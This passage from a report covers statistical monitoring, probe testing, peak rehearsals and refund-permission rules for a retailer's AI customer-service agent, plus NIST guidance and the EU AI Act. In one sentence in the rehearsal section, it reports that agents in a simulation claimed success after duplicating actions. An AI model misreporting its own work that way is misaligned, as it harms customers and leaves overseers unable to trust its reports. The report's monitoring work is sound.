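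Cobb and Van Looveren tested the method on simulated data with two groups. It had to detect a change within one group while the sizes of both could change freely. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended level, and it detected these changes more often than a simpler approach that selects baseline cases with a similar context. In a related simulation, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts pushed the false-alarm rates of ordinary tests far from the intended level.

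The researchers also tested the method on photographs in six broad classes. It detected changes to the images within one or two classes more often than an ordinary test did, but the two did about equally well when three or more classes changed. A retailer would therefore benefit most from the method when a fault affects only a few types of request.

The method assumes that every context at the peak also had some chance of occurring in the baseline. It fails for questions about a phone released in November, which have no comparable baseline cases. Using the date as the context fails for the same reason. The baseline can contain contexts that the peak lacks, so it can cover the whole year.

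The test can also miss a fault if staff include too much context. Suppose they include the speed of the order database, and the baseline contains a few slow evenings when the agent wrongly refused refunds. If the database is slow again at the peak, the test will treat the same wrong refusals as normal. The test also detects any unexplained change in behaviour, including an improvement, so someone still has to check whether the new behaviour is worse.

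### Limits that allow for day-to-day variation

The log records every escalation, so escalation rates don't need an audit. Their main problem, as described earlier, is that binomial alarm limits ignore normal variation between days, so they become far too narrow at high volume. The statistician David Laney proposed a correction, the p′ chart, which estimates this variation from the data.

*Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the formula. Let *p̄* be the average rate, and let *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* be the rate and number of cases on day *i*. The binomial standard deviation for that day is

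*σᵢ* = √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*nᵢ*)

The chart expresses each day's distance from the average in these units, *zᵢ* = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)/*σᵢ*. It then takes the average size of the change in *z* from one day to the next and divides it by 1.128, the average gap between two random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The result is *σz*, and the alarm limits are

*p̄* ± 3 × *σᵢ* × *σz*

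A p′ chart has the same limits as an ordinary chart when *σz* is 1, according to *overdispersion and underdispersion*, a help page for Minitab's statistics software. A higher value means the rate varies more than the binomial formula predicts. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids at three hospital sites, first compared the observed variation with the binomial prediction, then chose a p′ chart because the excess variation risked false alarms.

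Allowing for extra variation can change the conclusions a good deal. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals using a related correction. Several hospitals stood out before the correction, but after it, one was worse than expected and one was better.

For the hypothetical retailer, the average is 10% and the day-to-day standard deviation is about 0.5 points, which makes *σz* about 2.4. The limits on an ordinary day are then 8.5% and 11.5%. On the busiest day they are 9.3% and 10.7%, so the harmless rate of 10.5% after a storm no longer raises an alarm.

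These limits are still too narrow at the peak. The p′ chart multiplies the binomial standard deviation by a fixed factor, so its limits shrink as volume grows, just as the binomial ones do. But extra customers don't average out the real differences between days. If those differences stay the same, the true standard deviation on the busiest day is 0.46 points, and the p′ limits would cause a false alarm on about one such day in seven. *The I′-chart*, a newer paper, gives limits that match those of the p′ chart, so they should also be too narrow at the peak.

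The retailer can correct this by estimating the two kinds of variation separately. The variance on an ordinary day is 0.5² = 0.25. The binomial formula accounts for 0.045 of this, and the remaining 0.205 comes from real differences between days. On the busiest day the binomial part falls to 0.009, so the total is 0.214. Three standard deviations are then 1.4 points, and the limits are 8.6% and 11.4%. This assumes that the real differences between days are no larger at a peak, which is hard to check with so few past peaks. Limits this wide also miss small faults, such as the 0.5-point fall when the agent stopped escalating stolen accounts.

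### Tests that staff can check at any time

On the busiest day, staff will check the monitor repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If they apply a standard 5% test ten times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Dividing the 5% among the tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but makes real faults harder to detect.

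*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test designed for continual checking. The test uses a sample of baseline cases to calculate an upper limit on the baseline error rate. Staff set a tolerance, which is the rise in the error rate they will accept, such as 2 percentage points. As each new case with a known outcome arrives, the test calculates a lower limit on the current error rate. It raises an alarm when that lower limit exceeds the baseline's upper limit plus the tolerance.

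The lower limits form a confidence sequence, which means they are very likely to be correct at every point, however often someone checks them. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

The tolerance allows the test to ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas set it at a 10-point rise in errors and distorted images of handwritten digits with motion blur, zigzag lines or a change in the digit's position. Only the change in position consistently exceeded the tolerance, though to a human eye it is arguably the least harmful of the three. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

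The test responds to a higher error rate, whatever the cause. If the retailer applies it to the overall error rate, with a baseline of 1.7% and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, it will eventually raise an alarm over the rise to 3.8%, even though that rise comes entirely from a change in the mix of requests. To detect a change in the error rate within a type of request, the retailer has to run a separate test on each type, with a smaller allowance for false alarms in each.

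Stratified audits help most here. Suppose the error rate on refund exceptions rises from 8% to 11%. Even a test designed for this increase, with a known baseline and a 5% false-alarm limit, needs about 540 audited refund exceptions on average, which takes less than a day at 645 refund-exception checks a day. A test on the overall rate, which rises from 3.8% to 5.0%, needs about 1,700 audits, or nearly two days. Real tests need more audits because the size of the increase isn't known in advance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method takes longer to detect less harmful changes.

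When the error rate can vary over time, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses the average rate since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does the same. A long period of low error rates can therefore hide a new fault. After 50 days at 1.7%, for example, one day at 5% leaves the average below 1.8%. The retailer should restart the test when the peak begins.

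Another solution is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test signals a change. False alarms will eventually happen, but the average time to the first one is at least 1/*δ* cases, where *δ* is the false-alarm limit of each test. With 1,000 audits a day, a limit of 1% guarantees an average of only 100 cases, about a tenth of a day. To guarantee an average of 20 days, the retailer needs a limit of 1 in 20,000, which slows down detection.

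### Tests that adapt to new inputs

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to identify the kind of change. Their method scores each new case by how far the model's prediction was from the right answer. It then calculates the share of baseline cases with a higher score, so a very wrong prediction gives a low share. If nothing has changed, these shares are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

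The method treats the test as a series of bets that the numbers are not evenly spread. An imaginary bettor starts with $1. One such bet pays off when the number is low, multiplying the money by 1.4 if the number is 0.1 and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. The monitor can raise an alarm when the bettor reaches $100. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. No bet multiplies the money by more than 1.5, so an alarm takes at least 12 cases.

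A second series of bets uses only the inputs. If it indicates that they have changed, the method gives more weight to baseline cases that resemble the new ones. At the retailer's peak, those would be past refund exceptions. Together, the two series suggest whether the change is seasonal or a fault.

| Inputs | Prediction errors, after adjustment | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | As expected | Mild change in inputs, no alarm |
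| Changed | Unexpected | Inputs too different from the baseline |
| Unchanged | Unexpected | Right answers have changed |

Prinster and colleagues tested the adjustment on data from an American survey of medical spending. They changed the mix of people without making the predictions less reliable. WATCH adapted to the change without raising an alarm, but a standard betting test raised one.

They also measured how many cases each test needed to detect a harmful change in which answers were correct. WATCH needed an average of 116 cases on the medical data, compared with 537 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. On two other datasets it needed 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. WATCH's advantage was much smaller overall between versions that allow an occasional false alarm. Those versions needed 102 cases against 111, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193. At 1,000 audits a day, all of these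 delays are shorter than a day, though the retailer's faults may be subtler than the changes in the experiments.

WATCH's diagnosis is likely to be least useful at a seasonal peak. It identifies a change in the right answers only if the inputs look the same as before, and at a peak they almost never do. If the retailer extends its returns period while its request mix changes, both series may signal a change, and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs. Staff might then collect more December examples instead of correcting the returns policy in the agent's instructions.

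WATCH and the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas both need the right answer for each case they use, so delays in getting those answers slow them down. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about how cases are related. The theory behind WATCH originally left out one such assumption, that future cases may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. A corrected version includes it, and the researchers say their experiments are unaffected. During a peak, one storm or slow database can produce hundreds of similar mistakes in a row, and a test that treats them as independent will overestimate the evidence.

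### Sending the same requests before and during the peak

A probe set avoids many of these problems because the retailer controls the requests and knows the right outcomes. If the agent handles the same requests worse on Black Friday than in October, something in the system has changed, such as the model, its instructions or the speed of its tools. If it handles them equally well but errors on live requests exceed the mix-adjusted rate, the customers' requests are more likely to be the cause.

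The number of runs depends on the size of the fault. If success rates are *p*₁ before and *p*₂ during the peak, and *p̄* is their average, the number needed in each period is

[1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% test. A fall from 95% to 90% takes about 435 runs in each period, and a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200. These should be different requests, because running 87 requests five times each gives less information if the agent tends to fail on the same ones.

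Comparing each request's result with its own earlier result can reduce the number of requests needed. If 7% of the requests change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the net fall is still 5 points, but about 280 requests are enough to detect it. Either number is tiny compared with the 100,000 conversations on the busiest day, so the probes would add very little load.

When the probes run matters more than what they cost. If they all run at nine in the morning, they can't reveal a fault that appears only in the evening rush. To compare the evening separately, the retailer needs enough runs in those hours alone. It should also send each probe as a new conversation, because a fault may affect only some servers and a conversation may stay on the same server, as happened at Anthropic. Even then, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only three or four of 435 probes.

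The probes also have to use the same systems as real customers, but without paying out real money. A test account can prevent real payouts, but if its orders are in a separate, lightly used database, the probes will succeed while the customers' database is failing.

Even when the probe requests stay identical, the date in the model's input changes every day, and Zahran and colleagues found that moving it by one day can change some answers. The retailer can estimate this effect by running the probes on several ordinary days before the peak. If the returns policy changes and staff don't update the expected answers, an agent that follows the new policy appears to fail, while one that still follows the old policy passes. The probes also don't cover new types of request until someone adds them.

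A different kind of probe checks which model is answering. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a model for short random strings or numbers. The replies follow different patterns in different models, so a classifier can learn to tell the models apart. Before testing a suspect service, they run a small trial with known models to decide how many requests the test needs.

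This method could reveal that a provider is using a fallback model for some requests. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These results cover only pairs of models that were different enough to distinguish. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the substitute's share, so detecting a fallback used for 3% of requests would take about ten times as many.

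Zhang and colleagues also used the method to compare providers that claimed to offer the same model. They found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to coarser arithmetic and differences in low-level software. Such differences might have little effect on the retailer's customers. A change in reasoning effort could affect them more, but the method isn't designed to detect one. If the method raised an alarm on Black Friday, the retailer would still need its ordinary probes to find out whether the agent was handling refunds worse.

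## How should testing, staffing and the agent's permissions change for a peak?

Before a peak, a retailer should rehearse with realistic requests, heavy load and faulty tools all at once, and check the agent's decisions as well as its speed. During the peak, reviewers can't keep up, so the retailer has to decide which actions the agent may take alone. Afterwards, it should audit the agent's decisions and keep the requests for next year's tests. At least one large online business already tests its computing capacity and finishes major changes months in advance. Nobody appears to have tested most of the other measures on an agent during a real peak. Neither American guidance nor EU law deals with seasonal surges.

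### A rehearsal at Shopify

Shopify runs online shops for millions of merchants. From April to October 2025, it ran five large tests in which simulated shoppers browsed, filled baskets and paid (Shopify, 2025). Its engineers also moved traffic away from whole regions and, in separate exercises, slowed the network and made parts of it fail.

The first two tests caused errors in core operations and queues at the checkout. In the fourth, traffic hit limits and was unexpectedly rerouted to other regions, and the original regions were slow to recover. Partway through, engineers added logged-in shoppers, who made up only a small share of the traffic but hit rate limits that anonymous shoppers never reached. A retailer that rehearses only its most common requests could miss similar faults.

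Shopify aimed to simulate 150% of the previous year's peak. According to ByteByteGo's *How Shopify Prepares for Black Friday*, the real peak in 2025 was 489 million requests a minute. That is 172% of the 284 million in 2024. It is hard to tell whether the tests were large enough, because the highest test figure Shopify gives, 200 million, is below the 2024 peak and presumably counts something else.

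Shopify's tests measured availability. The company reports errors, queues, memory use and failover, but not whether any system made the right decision. It had earlier defined this kind of test as a check that its platform can handle the traffic. That may be enough for a checkout, where most failures are obvious, but an agent can reply promptly and still refuse a valid refund. Shopify published its account before the peak, so the account doesn't show how well the preparations worked.

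### Rehearsing the agent's decisions

A retailer can test the agent's decisions using last November's conversations. Staff choose a few thousand, remove personal details and record the right outcome for each under this year's rules. They add requests that didn't exist last year, such as questions about new products. Software then sends them all to the agent at the rate expected in the busiest hours, about 110 conversations a minute for the hypothetical retailer.

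A recorded conversation can be replayed as a test only until the agent's reply differs from last year's. If the old agent asked for a photo of the broken lamp and the new one asks for the order number, the customer's next recorded message won't answer the question. A language model can play the customer instead, using the facts of the recorded case, but it may be more patient than a real shopper on Cyber Monday.

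For testing, the agent needs copies of its tools, including a refund tool that records payments without sending money. Engineers can make these copies fail in realistic ways, such as reporting a timeout after recording a refund or returning an hour-old stock record. They should then score each conversation by the records in the copied tools, not by the agent's last message, because agents in Li's simulation usually reported success even after duplicating an action.

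Running the same requests four times separates the effects of load and faults. Suppose the error rates are as follows.

| | Tools working | Tools failing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Peak load | 4.0% | 11.0% |

Load alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate and faults alone add 2.2, so a team that tested them separately would expect a rate of 6.2% at the peak. A further 4.8 points appear only when both occur together, perhaps because retries overwhelm a database that is already busy.

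Shopify ran four of its five tests at night. A retailer that rents its model from a provider can also test at night, but the test can't recreate the demand from the provider's other customers on the evening of Cyber Monday. Engineers can imitate the effects of that demand only roughly, by delaying or rejecting some of the agent's calls to the model.

### Testing each fallback as a separate system

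A smaller fallback model makes different mistakes from the usual one, so it needs its own baseline for each type of request. That baseline also helps the retailer decide which requests to send to the fallback model.

Suppose the fallback has to take 30,000 of the 100,000 conversations on the busiest day, and that it gets 1.5% of order-status questions and 16% of refund exceptions wrong, compared with 1% and 8% for the usual model. If the software chooses conversations at random, the fallback receives 18,000 order-status questions and 12,000 refund exceptions and makes 1,050 more mistakes than the usual model would. If it receives only order-status questions, it makes 150 more.

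The rehearsal should also include the switch, because a model that takes over halfway through a conversation may have no record of a refund the previous one already requested. It should test the switch back too, since Shopify's regions were slow to return.

In *The Silent Threat to Retailers' Biggest Quarter*, Benders warns that retailers short of computing capacity may have to switch to smaller models that make more mistakes. He advises them to monitor output quality as well as response times and errors. The advice is sensible, but Benders works for New Relic, which sells monitoring tools, and he gives no test results.

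### What a change freeze costs

Shopify finishes its migrations and architectural changes months before Black Friday. A freeze for an agent should cover the model version, instructions, tools, and retry and timeout settings. The October baseline then stays valid, and if the agent's behaviour changes during the peak, staff can rule out their own edits. Even if a retailer fixes the version of a rented model, the provider can still change the software that runs it. Anthropic's misrouting fault in 2025 became much worse after a change of that kind.

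A freeze is harmful when the shop's rules have to change. If the hypothetical retailer extends its returns period but leaves the agent's instructions alone, the agent wrongly refuses about 10,000 requests on the busiest day. If adding a paragraph to the instructions affected some unrelated answers and raised the error rate by half a percentage point, it would cause 500 mistakes, so the retailer should make the edit.

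Staff can often avoid having to change the agent during the freeze by writing seasonal policies beforehand. For example, they can add a rule that customers may return anything bought in November or December until 31 January, then test the agent with return dates before and after the deadline.

Refund rules may also change in January. In its holiday advice to merchants, Shopify suggests offering exchanges or store credit instead of cash refunds once the season ends. Reviewers may still have December cases in the queue then, so the new instructions have to specify which rule applies to those cases.

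Some edits will still be urgent. Staff can run the probe set with the new instructions, apply them to 5% of conversations and keep the old version ready to restore. In one of the busiest hours, this trial would cover about 330 conversations, including 132 refund exceptions. At an error rate of 8%, the margin of error for those exceptions is 4.6 percentage points, so the trial could reveal a serious fault but not a slight one. During that hour, two customers with the same request may get different answers.

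### More reviewers, and a rule that backfires

Temporary reviewers can help clear a peak's backlog much sooner. At its usual capacity of 2,400 cases a day, the hypothetical retailer takes 19 days to clear the queue from its busiest day. If temporary staff raise capacity by half, to 3,600, that day ends with 6,400 cases waiting instead of 7,600. The team can then clear 1,600 old cases a day instead of 400, which empties the queue in four days.

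The rehearsal can train new reviewers. If they handle the cases the agent escalates, managers can compare the reviewers' decisions with the known answers and see how many cases they settle in a day.

The retailer could also limit what the agent does alone when the review queue gets long. For example, the agent might normally grant refunds of up to $100, but only up to $30 whenever a new case would wait more than a day for a reviewer. Refunds above the limit would go to the reviewers. This looks prudent, because the agent can't make expensive mistakes while everyone is too busy to notice them.

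However, the rule also lengthens the queue. Suppose the agent would grant half of all refund exceptions, and a quarter of those refunds are between $30 and $100. On the busiest day, the queue exceeds a day's work after about seven and a half hours. The limit then drops, which sends another 3,400 cases to the reviewers by midnight, so the day ends with 11,000 cases waiting instead of 7,600.

The rule does more damage in the following weeks. On an ordinary day, the lower limit sends reviewers 250 extra cases, which cuts their spare capacity from 400 cases to 150. The queue takes more than 57 days to shrink to a day's work. The limit then returns to $100, and the remaining cases take another six days to clear. Recovery takes about nine weeks in total, instead of 19 days.

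No retailer appears to have published a test of such a rule. The nearest comparisons are Deng's simulation, which tied the software's permissions to recent audits, and YouTube's 2020 decision to do the opposite and give its software more freedom when reviewers were scarce.

### Hold, allow or refuse

The lower limit backfires because every refund above it goes to a reviewer. The retailer could instead allow some of these refunds and correct the mistakes later, or refuse them. To compare the costs, let *q* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *s* the share of that loss the retailer can recover afterwards. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *D* the average harm of the delay, and *H* the harm of refusing a customer who was entitled to the action. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

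- allow: *qL*(1 − *s*)
- hold for a reviewer: *c* + *D*
- refuse: (1 − *q*)*H*

Suppose the agent is wrong about 8% of $60 refunds and the retailer can't recover any of that money. Letting the agent issue such a refund without review then costs $4.80 on average. If a review costs $4 and each day of waiting does $1 of harm, holding the refund for review costs about $4 on an ordinary day, when a reviewer sees it within hours. At the end of the busiest day, the wait is about three days and holding the refund costs $7, so it is cheaper to let the agent issue it.

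With these figures, the refund limit should rise with the queue, from $50 on an ordinary day ($4 ÷ 0.08) to about $88 at the peak ($7 ÷ 0.08). This is the opposite of the rule that backfired, but it assumes that the agent is as accurate as usual. If its error rate on these refunds doubles to 16%, the limit at the peak should be about $44. A retailer that stops its audits to help with the queue won't know the error rate, so it won't know which limit is right.

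The calculation also understates the delay from holding a case, because it leaves out the customers behind it in the queue. A team that settles 2,400 cases a day settles one every 36 seconds on average. Holding one more case at the end of the busiest day therefore delays about 38,000 later customers by 36 seconds each, or almost 16 days of waiting in total.

The best choice depends on how easily the retailer can undo the action and how much a delay hurts the customer. The choices in this table are untested judgements.

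| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Harm of a delay | Choice at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $60 in store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | Small | Allow |
| Cancel an order before dispatch | Yes, if the item is still in stock | Large, because the parcel may leave | Allow |
| Refund $900 to a new bank account | Rarely | Moderate | Hold |
| Change a delivery address just after a password reset | Not once the parcel has left | Moderate | Refuse until the customer proves their identity |

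Refusing a refund saves reviewers' time only if the customer accepts the refusal. Many will write again, and some of their original requests will have been valid. Offering store credit instead also has limits, because a customer may have a legal right to the money.

### After the peak

If the retailer lets the agent act and plans to correct mistakes later, somebody has to look for the mistakes that customers don't report. Software can find some of them by comparing every refund with its order and listing the claims that the retailer paid twice.

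Other mistakes need human judgement. Once the queue is shorter, auditors can check a larger random sample of peak decisions from each type of request and each model that answered. If they find a repeated mistake, such as refusals based on the old returns period, staff can search the log for similar cases and repay those customers.

Some outcomes will still be unknown, so staff should count them separately. Suppose auditors sample 1,000 refunds, and by mid-January they know that 27 were wrong and 873 were right. If they ignore the other 100, they will calculate an error rate of 3.0%, but the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. The unresolved cases may well include the hardest ones, so the retailer should set a later date for a final count.

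Next year's baseline should leave out hours with a known fault. It should keep hours when the database was slow but working, if that is likely to happen again, because a baseline made only from the smoothest hours would cause false alarms next November. Replies from a fallback should go in a separate baseline for that fallback.

The requests stay useful even if the retailer replaces its model in spring. Staff must first update the correct answers to match current policy, but they can then send the new agent the requests from several past Novembers and measure its error rate on each set. This partly makes up for the small number of past peaks, although it can't reproduce the strain on systems and people.

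Shopify planned a debrief after Black Friday 2025 to compare its monitoring data with how its merchants had fared. A retailer could similarly compare its agent's dashboards with the errors that auditors find later, to learn which alarms were useful.

### Official guidance and EU law

In March 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues, a survey based on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It distinguishes operational monitoring, which covers whether the infrastructure provides consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which covers whether the system still works as intended. Shopify's rehearsals mostly concerned operational monitoring, but an agent that grants refunds needs both.

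Several of the problems Rao and colleagues list get worse at a peak. Human checks are hard to expand as fast as a system grows, right answers often arrive late or never, and organisations lack agreed baselines and thresholds. Their open questions include how often to monitor and whether particular events should change the schedule. They don't discuss seasonal surges. The growth they describe comes from new users and locations, and they give no instructions for handling it. AWS gives more specific advice, which is to collect baselines from both peak and off-peak periods, but it sells the services involved.

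Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. A system's lifetime includes its busiest days, but the article doesn't mention volume or set a sample size, frequency or staffing level.

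Many retail agents probably fall outside this duty. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that high-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. An agent that decides who may pay for a television in instalments might count as high-risk, but one that only answers questions and grants refunds probably doesn't.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover Article 72, so that article falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists the duty as in force with a grace period. But providers have little to check a system against until the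 postponed requirements apply.

For credit scoring, that will be three days after Cyber Monday 2027, so the first Black Friday under the full rules will be in 2028. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The regulation also removed a plan for a compulsory monitoring template so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance could cover how monitoring should change when volume rises fivefold, but the amended article does not require this.
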